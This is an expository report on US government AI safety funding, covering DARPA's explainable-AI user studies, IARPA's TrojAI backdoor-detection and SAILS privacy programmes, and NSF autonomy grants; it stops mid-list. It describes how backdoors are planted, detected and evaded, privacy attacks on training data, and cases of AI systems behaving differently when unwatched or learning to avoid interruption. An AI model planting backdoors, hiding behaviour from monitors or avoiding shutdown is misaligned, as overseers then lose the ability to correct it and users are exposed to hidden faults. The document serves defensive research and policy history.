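Several teams studied *visual question answering*, in which a program answers a question about a picture. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), partly funded by DARPA, asked 280 online workers to predict such a program's behaviour. Some saw the program's confidence and others saw maps of the image regions that most influenced its answer, but neither significantly improved their predictions.

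Practice did help people predict the program's behaviour. Those who had not seen its results were 63% accurate at guessing whether it would be right, and feedback on 50 examples raised this by 13 percentage points. Feedback also raised their accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21% to 51%. They learned, for example, that the program usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. An explanation therefore has to help more than a few minutes' experience with the system, which is easy to provide.

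A team at SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, got a more encouraging result. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people made more than 10,000 predictions about whether a program would correctly answer a question about an image. Explanations improved the predictions significantly only when the program was wrong. That makes sense, since a map that highlights the wrong object warns the user, while one that highlights the right object mostly confirms what the user already expected.

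The study's statistical test seems to have treated each prediction as independent, though each person made many, which would make the result look more certain than it was. Participants who saw every type of explanation did no better than those who saw fewer, and some said they had too much to take in. When the program was wrong, people who rated the explanations as more helpful made worse predictions, so users' ratings are a poor way to find out whether an explanation works.

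### Guessing a secret picture

SRI used a game as a more practical measure. In *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a program secretly chose one of five similar pictures, and a player tried to identify it by asking questions. The program's answers were often wrong, so players had to decide which to believe. Sixty-nine people played 1,469 games in total. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect.

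| Explanation | Games won | p |
|---|---|---|
| None (first sessions) | 61.2% | – |
| Maps of important image regions | 66.7% | 0.1 |
| Answers to five related questions | 71.5% | 0.002 |
| Both | 69.0% | 0.03 |

The related questions worked best. If the program's answers contradict one another, the player knows to be suspicious without having to interpret a map. Ray and colleagues also found that incorrect explanations could leave players worse off than having no explanations.

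Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested that danger with the cooking-video system. They divided 160 online workers into four groups. One group worked alone, one saw only the system's answers, and one saw the answers with their real explanations. The last group saw the same answers with explanations that belonged to different questions. The answers were right 80% of the time in all three groups that saw them.

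People who saw the real explanations made fewer mistakes than any other group. People who saw only the answers did not do significantly better than those working alone. People with the mismatched explanations made the most mistakes, partly because they rejected correct answers.

However, real explanations did not make people significantly better at predicting the system's answers to new questions. DARPA had hoped explanations would help people both check particular answers and understand the system, but they helped only with the first to any noticeable degree. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported a more positive result on understanding in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*. They found that explanations helped people build suitable mental models of a fake-news detector and adjust their trust to its limitations.

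### What DARPA concluded

DARPA's Matt Turek summarised the programme's user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. About 10,800 participants worked unsupervised, for example online, and 1,900 worked with a researcher guiding them. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

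These conclusions fit the individual studies well, though Turek gave no figures for the size of the effects. Turek also described a Rutgers University system that explains a diagnosis from a chest scan by showing similar examples from its training data. Radiologists could predict the program's diagnosis better than they could identify the condition. The system succeeded in making the program predictable, but a radiologist who can predict its diagnosis does not necessarily know whether that diagnosis is correct.

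The Oregon State team concluded that people needed a procedure as well as an explanation. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Users first write down what they think the agent should do. Then they watch what it does, study the explanation and write down why they think it acted that way.

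The team compared people who followed this procedure with people who had the same explanations but no procedure. Those who followed it reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent, while the others averaged 6.3. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct. The procedure takes time, so it suits an operator testing a drone before a mission better than a driver with two seconds to react.

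### Did DARPA need black boxes at all?

In its solicitation, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph that placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the less accurate but easier to explain end. They called the graph "notional", meaning it did not plot measurements.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this trade-off in a 2019 article that urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one. Rudin also argued that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. On this view, a court or hospital should start with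 a model that people can read.

This argument is strong for tables of data, and DARPA's graph provided no evidence against it. It is weaker for photographs and video, where individual pixels mean little and deep networks had a large lead. DARPA also funded interpretable models as one of its three strategies, so it did not rely only on explaining black boxes afterwards.

The programme's results suggest that explaining a model's decisions need not make it less accurate. Turek described guided zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects some of the network's mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This only partly answers Rudin, because the classifier is still a deep network whose workings nobody can read.

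### Maps that barely depend on the network

Researchers also criticised saliency maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers in image networks with random ones, which erased everything the networks had learned, and then redrew the maps. Maps from some methods barely changed. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they could not be explaining what the network had learned.

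Such a map can easily fool people. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map outlines the dog, the explanation looks right whether or not the network relied on the dog to choose the label. Nourani's participants rated the mismatched explanations as less useful, but those explanations pointed to irrelevant parts of a video. A misleading explanation that outlined the right object would be much harder to notice.

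Other saliency methods passed Adebayo's test. Oregon State's maps depend on the network by construction, because they show how much its output changes when an object changes. But Grad-CAM, which passed the test, was among the methods that made no difference to Chandrasekaran's participants. Explanations therefore need separate tests of whether they are true of the model and whether they help the person reading them.

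### From users to mechanisms

DARPA's programme focused on the people using the system. Much current research, known as *mechanistic interpretability*, instead studies the computations inside the model, and its results are mainly for researchers and developers who want to check what a model is doing. The two approaches overlap in Raytheon BBN's labelled neurons, which were an early attempt to describe a network's internal parts but were meant to help a user understand an answer.

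In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how a language model worked out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to the concept, which led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features do what the researchers thought.7Such a test requires no user study, whereas DARPA's main test was whether people did better at a task.

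The same work shows why it is risky to rely on an explanation that a model writes. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had used one path to estimate the total and another to get the last digit. DARPA's solicitation had suggested training a second network to generate explanations, and a user might find such an explanation clear and helpful even if it were false.

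However, a correct account of a model's internals may be little use to the people DARPA had in mind. Charles River's first StarCraft scenario failed because the helper's behaviour was too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour, and a modern language model is far more complicated than that helper.

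## What did IARPA fund, and when did it turn to AI security?

In 2016 IARPA mostly funded uses of AI for intelligence work, such as forecasting cyber-attacks and searching video. It turned to the security of AI itself in December 2018, when it announced TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors in models, and SAILS, a programme on models that leak their training data. TrojAI's researchers became good at finding backdoors in small models of a familiar kind. However, they could not guarantee that a backdoor would be removed, and some of their best detectors for large language models did no better than chance when the backdoor worked less reliably.

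### What Matheny asked for

At the Carnegie Mellon workshop, Matheny called for verification, validation, security and control. He also wanted AI systems to be auditable, which he described as a weaker form of being explainable. An auditable system records enough for someone to check afterwards what it did and what information it used, even if nobody can say why a network weighed that information as it did. Engineers can build such a system without first solving the problems that DARPA's XAI teams ran into.

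Matheny was especially interested in rare, high-stakes events, where machine learning is weakest because it depends on plentiful data. Countries prepare for nuclear tests too rarely to supply thousands of training examples, yet an intelligence agency must notice when one does. Matheny said that IARPA generally kept outliers in its data until it was sure they were errors. He also said that national defence decisions are made more slowly and with a longer view of future events.

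He ended by inviting anyone, regardless of qualifications, to propose either a large research project or a "seedling", a small study meant to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt".

### What IARPA was funding in 2016

IARPA's programmes at the time had other aims. MICrONS tried to improve machine learning by working out the algorithms that the brain uses. CAUSE aimed to predict cyber-attacks earlier than existing methods could, and Robert Rahmer of IARPA said at the technical workshop that it was still being put together. Mercury was another forecasting programme. In a later public contest, the Mercury Challenge, entrants forecast civil unrest and military activity in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2016 IARPA also asked researchers for ideas about datasets for training AI.

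There is no record of an IARPA programme from 2016 aimed at making AI safe. In December 2020, IARPA's website listed 18 AI projects, none of which had AI safety as its stated aim. Several use AI to protect something else. VirtUE, for example, looked for unusual behaviour by computer users that might indicate an attack. But the list is weak evidence, because it leaves out TrojAI, which had started by then, and does not cover seedlings. IARPA may have paid for a small safety study without leaving a public record.

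One reason for the delay may be that the problem was new. The White House research plan, which Matheny helped to oversee, mentioned attackers who contaminate training data, but researchers first demonstrated a backdoor in an image classifier in 2017, in *BadNets*. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the research literature was still at an early stage when TrojAI began.

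By April 2019 Stacey Dixon had succeeded Matheny. In Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering*, she explained the new programmes by saying that people were going to rely on AI much more and that IARPA had not seen much research on these weaknesses.

### SAILS and the training data

IARPA posted a draft solicitation for SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) on 11 December 2018 and asked for comments by the end of January, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*. The programme was about privacy. An agency might train a model on secret or personal data and then let other people use the model, assuming they cannot recover the data from it. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) described two attacks that show this assumption can be wrong.

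In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If a model's prediction has 99.9% confidence for one patient's record and about 85% for similar ones, that patient's record was probably in the training set. If the set contained only people with a certain disease, the attacker learns that the patient probably has it.

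In *model inversion*, the attacker reconstructs the training data. Dixon gave the example of face recognition, where someone might use the trained algorithm to recreate the faces in the database.

Models can also leak data that they memorise by accident. Kegelmeyer (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, listed this among six weaknesses in slides that carry IARPA's name, and called the available remedies "distressingly shallow". The best-known remedy for memorisation is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be greatest on rare cases, which is a problem for an agency interested in them.

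IARPA does not appear to have published any results from SAILS. TrojAI has a much fuller record.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a classifier might read ordinary photographs of traffic signs correctly but give an answer the attacker chose, such as a speed limit, whenever a stop sign has a certain small sticker on it.

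An engineer would normally test the classifier on photographs it has not seen. If none of them shows the sticker, the backdoored model gets the same score as a clean one, however many photographs the engineer uses. The engineer also cannot try every sticker. A colour patch only five pixels square can have 256⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁰, different patterns, and the trigger could instead be a phrase or a tint over the whole picture.

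Checking the training data is often impossible too, because many organisations download or buy a finished model and never see the data. TrojAI therefore assumed that the user had only the model. IARPA wanted software that could quickly examine the model and find any trojan before anyone used it.

Backdoors are also hard to tell apart from other faults. A patch that makes a model misread a sign might be a planted trigger, or it might be an adversarial example, which an attacker can find in a model nobody has tampered with. Poor training can also cause mistakes. Reese and colleagues reported that false alarms from such causes were a problem throughout the programme.

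### 19,264 models

IARPA issued the TrojAI solicitation in May 2019, and work began in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other partners ran the tests and built 19,264 models for the test rounds, about half of them with trojans. They left another 28,235 models out of the official sets because they were surplus or did not meet the accuracy standards.

In each detection round, the research teams received some models labelled "clean" or "trojaned" and used them to develop a detector. They then sent the detector program to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on a machine cut off from the internet, so nobody could study the test models by hand. IARPA supplied fewer labelled models as the programme went on, and in some later rounds teams got just one of each kind.

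Each detector gave a probability that a model had a trojan. At first, NIST scored these probabilities mainly by cross-entropy, where lower is better. The score for one model is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan, it scores −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If it gives a 99.9% chance, it scores 6.9. A few confident mistakes can therefore make a detector's average score much worse.

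Teams responded by adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors. In one round, a team's program output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the best cross-entropy. Another program from the same team was better at telling trojaned models from clean ones but scored worse.

IARPA eventually switched its main measure to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adjusting the probabilities without changing their order does not improve the result.

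### Working backwards to the trigger

The more successful family of methods, *trigger inversion*, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a basic version works like this:

1. Pick one of the model's possible answers, such as "speed limit".
2. Start with an arbitrary patch and put it on some clean photographs of other signs.
3. Adjust the patch step by step so that the model labels more of them "speed limit", with a penalty for the size of the patch.
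4. Do the same for every other answer and compare the patches.

The search minimises L + λm, where L measures how far the model is from giving the chosen answer, m is the size of the patch and λ sets how much size matters. Enough changes can turn any picture into a picture of a speed-limit sign. If most answers need a patch of 300 pixels but one needs only 20, the model probably contains a shortcut to that answer.

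Searching every answer is slow. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, gives more computing time to answers whose patches are already small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two well-known methods. Scanning was even slower for models that find several objects in one picture, because the trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of ten minutes. The team's later method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

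Some classes differ so little that a small patch can make a clean model mistake one for the other, so finding such a patch doesn't prove tampering. The Purdue team gave the example of two people, Alex and Brian, who look identical except for their noses. A patch shaped like Brian's nose will make a clean model identify Alex as Brian. Their program, Ex-Ray, works out which features normally distinguish two classes and dismisses a suspected trigger that relies on the same ones. Adding Ex-Ray to one existing scanner raised accuracy by 17–41%.

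Text needs a further step because a program cannot gradually change one word into another. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities. On 3,839 language models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

All these searches assume that a trigger is fairly small and consistent. TrojAI researchers also found that an attacker who knows how the searches work can design a backdoor to evade them.

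### Looking for traces in the weights

*Weight analysis* looks for signs of tampering in the network's weights, without running the model. The simplest example, from the University of California, San Diego, uses the last layer of a classifier, which usually has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger can make the classifier label any picture a speed-limit sign, the row for "speed limit" has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, and its weights tend to add up to more than those in other rows.

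Suppose the rows of a five-answer classifier add up to 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 14.0. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (14.0 − 10.4) / (14.0 − 9.8) ≈ 0.86.

With five values, anything above about 0.71 is an outlier at 95% confidence, so an engineer should be suspicious of this model.

Most teams used many more measurements, such as the average and spread of the weights in every layer, and trained a second program to recognise the patterns typical of trojaned models. This program can check a new model very quickly, but training it takes a large collection of similar models, both clean and trojaned. The program also gives the user only a probability, whereas a person can test a reconstructed trigger.

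Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger networks. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires noticeable changes to its weights. In a large network doing a simple job, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect and be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary variations.

### How well did the detectors work?

The table gives the range of the best AUC in each round for which Reese and colleagues listed a result. They grouped some related methods with trigger inversion. In the game-playing rounds, for instance, SRI International measured how strongly each part of the scene affected a program's choices, without reconstructing a trigger.

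| Type of model | Models built | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Language tasks, before large language models | 6,882 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in pictures | 918 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing and control | 1,912 | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2,568 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
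| Large language models | 194 | 1.00 | – |

Even with these good scores, a detector could raise mostly false alarms where trojans are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Nine out of ten alarms would be correct in a TrojAI round, where half the models have trojans, but fewer than one in a hundred would be correct if only one downloaded model in a thousand had a trojan. The true proportion of trojaned models may be even lower. Reese and colleagues reported that tests on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system, though people had uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code.

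The detectors also depended heavily on the round they were built for. When NIST tested entries from three image rounds on models from the other two, many that had done well in their own round did badly on the others, although some teams' later entries transferred better. Moving from images to language took substantial new work each time.

Some false alarms revealed real flaws in clean models. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues called these shortcuts "natural trojans". A wolf detector that relies on snow has the same kind of fault, which can cause accidents without any attacker. Some of IARPA's methods for dealing with sabotage can therefore also find ordinary safety flaws.

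### Perfect scores on twelve language models

TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Teams from Purdue and SRI each achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round.

Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the planted response rather than the trigger, which could be almost any phrase. Training a backdoored model to reply with one fixed sentence links the words of that sentence so closely that, given the first word, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for a continuation that the model gives with suspiciously high confidence, whatever the prompt. Across a wider set of 125 models, some of them commercial, BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

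But the April 2024 test set had only twelve models, because building thousands, as in earlier rounds, was impractical for models this large. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

The official trojans in this round worked at least 95% of the time when the trigger was present. In a more worrying follow-up test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute took four detectors with perfect scores and tried them on twelve models whose trojans worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker if the model has millions of users. The same kind of test on older question-answering models had typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05, though model size alone may not explain the difference.

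BAIT also depends on the backdoor having a fixed response. It would have much less to find if the trigger made a model write insecure code, since the code would differ every time. A trigger can also be a topic or a feature of the whole conversation, rather than a phrase. These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues could report perfect scores and still call large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

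In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect certain backdoors. Reese and colleagues concluded from the same work that it may be possible to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it first.

### Can anyone remove a backdoor?

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, partly to study removal, because throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. A repair has to stop the trigger from working without damaging everything else, so the programme scored it by *fidelity*:

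fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀,

where S is how often the trigger works, A is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Erasing the whole model would stop the trigger but score close to zero.

SRI's best method for repairing image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It compares the network's internal activity with its activity on reference pictures and corrects whatever looks wrong. Deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time.

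Even a high score leaves some doubt, because the tests cover only the triggers that the testers know about. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is free of backdoors. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove them, and sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

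### After TrojAI

Peraton, one of TrojAI's contractors, reported in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025) that the programme was nearly complete by May 2025. In IARPA's final report, dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues advised organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. They recommended checking where models and data come from, having a dedicated team attack a model before it goes into critical use, and monitoring its behaviour afterwards.

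They also thought the programme was ending too soon. Its largest models had nine billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. It had not tested advanced reasoning models, or agents that use tools and act independently. An agent's backdoor could respond to a situation instead of a word. Reese and colleagues described an experimental agent that misbehaved only if it judged that nobody was watching. They wrote that other DARPA and IARPA programmes were looking to continue the work, but did not name them.

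## What did the National Science Foundation fund?

In 2016 NSF was paying universities to study how to verify the software in cars, drones and other machines, and it offered new money for work on robots that can assess their own limits. In 2023, with help from a private donor, it started a programme on the safety of systems that learn. By late 2026 NSF was awarding fewer grants, and the programme that had funded its largest 2016 award on sharing control between people and vehicles capped awards at less than a quarter of that amount.

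### Five properties of a robot that works alone

NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* solicitation, whose first deadline was 19 December 2016, offered $16.5 million for 25 to 40 awards. A "foundational" project on one ability could receive $350,000 to $700,000. An "integrative" project, which had to combine several abilities and test them in a physical machine, could receive up to $1.4 million.

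The idea predated the White House research plan. In May 2015 the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists set research directions, commissioned papers on autonomous systems in fields such as health care, defence and transport, according to Wright (2016) in *NSF Smart and Autonomous Systems Program*.

NSF wanted machines that could work for long periods with little or no human help. They were to be "cognizant, taskable, reflective, ethical, and knowledge-rich", and NSF gave an example of each:

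- *Cognizant.* The machine knows what it can and cannot do and anticipates its own failures. A driverless car should recognise when the surroundings, or its own condition, make self-driving unsuitable.
- *Taskable.* It turns a vague instruction into a plan. A robot assistant should work out what its user wants from a simple spoken request.
- *Reflective.* It monitors itself, repairs faults and learns from experience. A network of sensors should adjust its hardware and software to the place where it operates.
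- *Ethical.* It follows legal and social rules. A drone should turn off its camera when it points inside a private home.
- *Knowledge-rich.* It combines measurements with facts and common sense. An electricity grid should take account of coming events as well as its sensor readings.

The first property matters most for safety. Suppose an accident would be 500 times as bad as having a delivery robot ask a person for help. The robot should ask whenever its chance of an accident is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. But if it estimates the chance at 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, it will not ask. Robots are most likely to make this mistake in unfamiliar surroundings, where they most need help. A cognizant robot therefore has to detect unfamiliar conditions, which the monitors in DARPA's Assured Autonomy were also meant to do.

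NSF excluded research relevant only to software that doesn't control a physical machine. This was understandable in 2016, when the obvious dangers came from machines that could physically injure people, but it ruled out work on anything like a chatbot.

### Who can stop the robot?

NSF's requirements for the machine conflict. It should need almost no supervision, let people interrupt it, and avoid commands that violate "moral imperatives". The only mention of interruption is the word "interruptible", in a sentence about machines that take the initiative and do several tasks at once.

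Suppose the drone's operator tells it to keep filming a private home because there is smoke inside. If the drone refuses, it protects the family's privacy but may delay their rescue. NSF expected an ethical machine to recognise such conflicts and "correctly apply ethical decision making". An engineer would need a specification of the correct decision, and people disagree about which decision is correct even more than about which pictures show a car.

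The conflict is sharper when the command is to stop, because a robot that can refuse harmful commands may decide that stopping is harmful. It could be right, as when it is halfway through lifting a patient, but it could also be badly mistaken. A designer could make the robot always obey a stop command, whatever its moral reasoning. This is the safer default, since people can usually recover more easily from an unnecessary stop than from a wrong refusal. The designer still has to define a safe way to stop, because a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air.

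A robot that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid interruption. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each delivery, and its operator halts it half the time on one route. That route yields an average of 5 points, so the robot learns to take another route where nobody interrupts it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms do not acquire this bias, and that engineers can modify others to avoid it. NSF did not require applicants to address the problem.

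### What changed in 2018

NSF revised the solicitation in 2018, and NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* now had less money and stricter rules for evidence.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned funding | $16.5 million | $12 million |
| Expected awards | 25–40 | 15–25 |
| Largest project | $1.4 million | $1 million |
| Learning and self-repair | "Reflective" | "Adaptive" |
| Knowledge-rich | One of five properties | A requirement behind the other four |
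| Tests in integrative projects | On physical systems, preferably in real settings | The same, with stated hypotheses, controlled experiments and statistics |

The new testing rule was an improvement, because a successful demonstration does not show how often a robot fails. NSF also excluded pre-programmed factory robots. It wanted machines that could handle situations nobody had anticipated.

The ethical requirement became more realistic but arguably weaker. In 2016 the drone respected privacy by turning off its camera, but in 2018 it first weighed privacy against "complete surveillance". A machine that weighs its rules against its task can break a rule when the task seems important enough, so its behaviour depends heavily on who sets the weights. NSF kept the word "interruptible" but did not explain how it fitted with the rest.

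### Proofs for machines that move

NSF had a larger and older programme on cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The programme awarded about $856 million through 1,424 grants from 2009 to 2025 (Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, 2025, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*). The average grant was about $600,000. Many of the projects had little to do with AI or safety.

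For 2016, NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* programme offered $34 million and added autonomy as an emphasis. NSF asked how engineers could verify very large systems quickly, certify them in stages, and run fewer tests without making the systems less safe. NASA, a partner in the programme, was interested in assured autonomy for aviation. Proposals were due by 7 June, three weeks before the White House workshop at Carnegie Mellon, so these priorities did not come from the workshop.

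Engineers can make a controller safe by building the safety requirement into its design instead of trying to prove afterwards that the controller is safe. CPS-VO, the programme's online community for researchers, lists a project led by Aaron Ames on such "correct-by-design" software. In 2017 Ames and three colleagues published a method, the control barrier function, that works well for the car-following problem.

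Suppose a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. With gap d and speed v, the quantity h = d − 1.8v must never fall below zero. The method lets h shrink, but only at a rate of at most γh, where the engineer chooses γ. The closer the car gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If u is the leader's speed and a is the follower's acceleration, h changes at the rate u − v − 1.8a, so the rule becomes

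a ≤ (u − v + γh)/1.8.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and γ = 0.5. At a gap of 60 metres, h is 6 and the follower may accelerate at up to 1.7 metres per second squared. At 54 metres, h is zero and the follower may not accelerate. If the leader then slows to 27 metres per second, the follower must brake at 1.7 metres per second squared.

Any program, even a neural network, can propose the acceleration, and the rule changes the proposal only when it exceeds the limit. The rule therefore intervenes less than a monitor that takes over completely. It still needs brakes strong enough to enforce the limit and an accurate value for d, so it does not solve the camera problem.

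Another grant went to the University of Colorado Boulder for work on vehicle manoeuvres with safety guarantees. ARPG's *Verified Control of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the researchers tested the verified algorithms on an experimental vehicle called the Ninja Car. Because real tyres slip, such trials are a useful check on the proof's assumptions.

NSF's security programme funded work on software that was not part of a robot or vehicle. According to AIwire's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018), NSF announced $10 million over five years for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning in October 2018, as part of a set of 225 security and privacy projects worth $78.2 million. The centre, led by Pennsylvania State University, studied how to defend models against adversarial examples and contaminated training data. The centre received more than twice as much as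 NSF's main project on people and semi-autonomous vehicles.

### VeHICaL: sharing control with a person

That project was VeHICaL, short for Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems. It was led by Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, who had co-written *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. VeHICaL received $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm (2016), an engineering research centre to which two of the project's leaders belonged. NSF recorded Berkeley's share as $3.59 million. The grant was one of three large awards, worth more than $13 million in total, that NSF (2016) announced on 6 September. Another of the three was for a project on noise in cities.

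In a semi-autonomous vehicle, a person and a computer share control. Engineers usually design the controller and the driver's display separately, and an accident can happen even if both work correctly. For example, the car may hand back control while the driver believes the computer is still steering. The VeHICaL team wanted to design the two together and prove properties of the whole system, including the rules for switching control.

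That requires a mathematical model of the person. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that wants to change lanes but does not know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. The car moves slightly towards that lane and watches how the driver responds. Suppose it starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, and that attentive drivers slow down 80% of the time but distracted ones only 20%. If the driver slows down, the probability of attentiveness rises to 80%. If the car tries again and the driver slows down again, the probability rises to 94%.

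The car chooses its actions to maximise

r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λg,

where b is its belief about the driver, H measures the uncertainty in that belief, g is progress towards the car's goal, and λ sets how much progress matters. In the example, the first nudge reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

The car earns a reward for learning about the driver even when it does not need the information, so a badly chosen λ could make it nudge people needlessly. A driver may also react to a nudge in a way the model does not predict. To address this, three members of the team searched in 2018 for small departures from the predicted behaviour that would cause a collision. The basic method dates from 2016, so the team had probably developed much of it before the grant began.

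The team took a more cautious approach to robots moving among pedestrians. Its model gives each step a pedestrian might take a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q measures how well the step serves the person's presumed goal and β is the robot's confidence in the model. Suppose someone can walk straight to a door or turn aside, and Q is 2 higher for walking straight. The robot then gives walking straight a 98% probability if β is 2, but only 60% if β is 0.2.

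When the person unexpectedly turns aside, perhaps to avoid a puddle the robot cannot see, the robot lowers β and keeps clear of a larger area. It becomes more careful because its model has failed, which is close to what NSF meant by "cognizant". However, the robot reacts only after at least one surprising step, which may be too late if the person is already close. The team tested the method on real robots and in larger simulations.

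Another study looked at people who supervise several robots at once. An engineer can compute the *safe set*, all the positions and speeds from which a robot can still avoid an obstacle. A robot that uses the whole set turns at the last possible moment, so its supervisor cannot tell whether it has noticed the obstacle. The researchers learned where each supervisor thought the danger began and had the robot turn there. Supervisors then less often assumed that a robot had missed an obstacle it had noticed. This helped them judge when to step in without the kinds of written explanations or highlighted pictures that DARPA's XAI teams were testing.

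The project also produced Scenic, a programming language for describing types of scene. An engineer can specify bumper-to-bumper traffic, for example, and the computer generates random scenes that fit. The team used Scenic to test whether a particular model of car caused a vision system to miss vehicles, and to supply scenes to VerifAI, the toolkit that later tested Boeing's taxiing system.

By 2019 Seshia and colleagues were working with the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG on driverless-car tests at a site in California. A later summary, also titled *VeHICaL*, says that commercial simulators had integrated Scenic and VerifAI. The team's own reports show that engineers found the tools useful, but not that vehicles became safer. The hoped-for "provable guarantees" also depend on a mathematical model of the person, and nobody can prove that a tired driver will behave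 as it predicts.

### What NSF required in 2023

NSF then set up a programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in which every project had to be about safety. In the call for proposals, posted in February 2023, NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 awards of up to $1.5 million each. Its partners were the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. NSF barred employees of both partners from taking part in proposals.

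Each proposal had to do six things:

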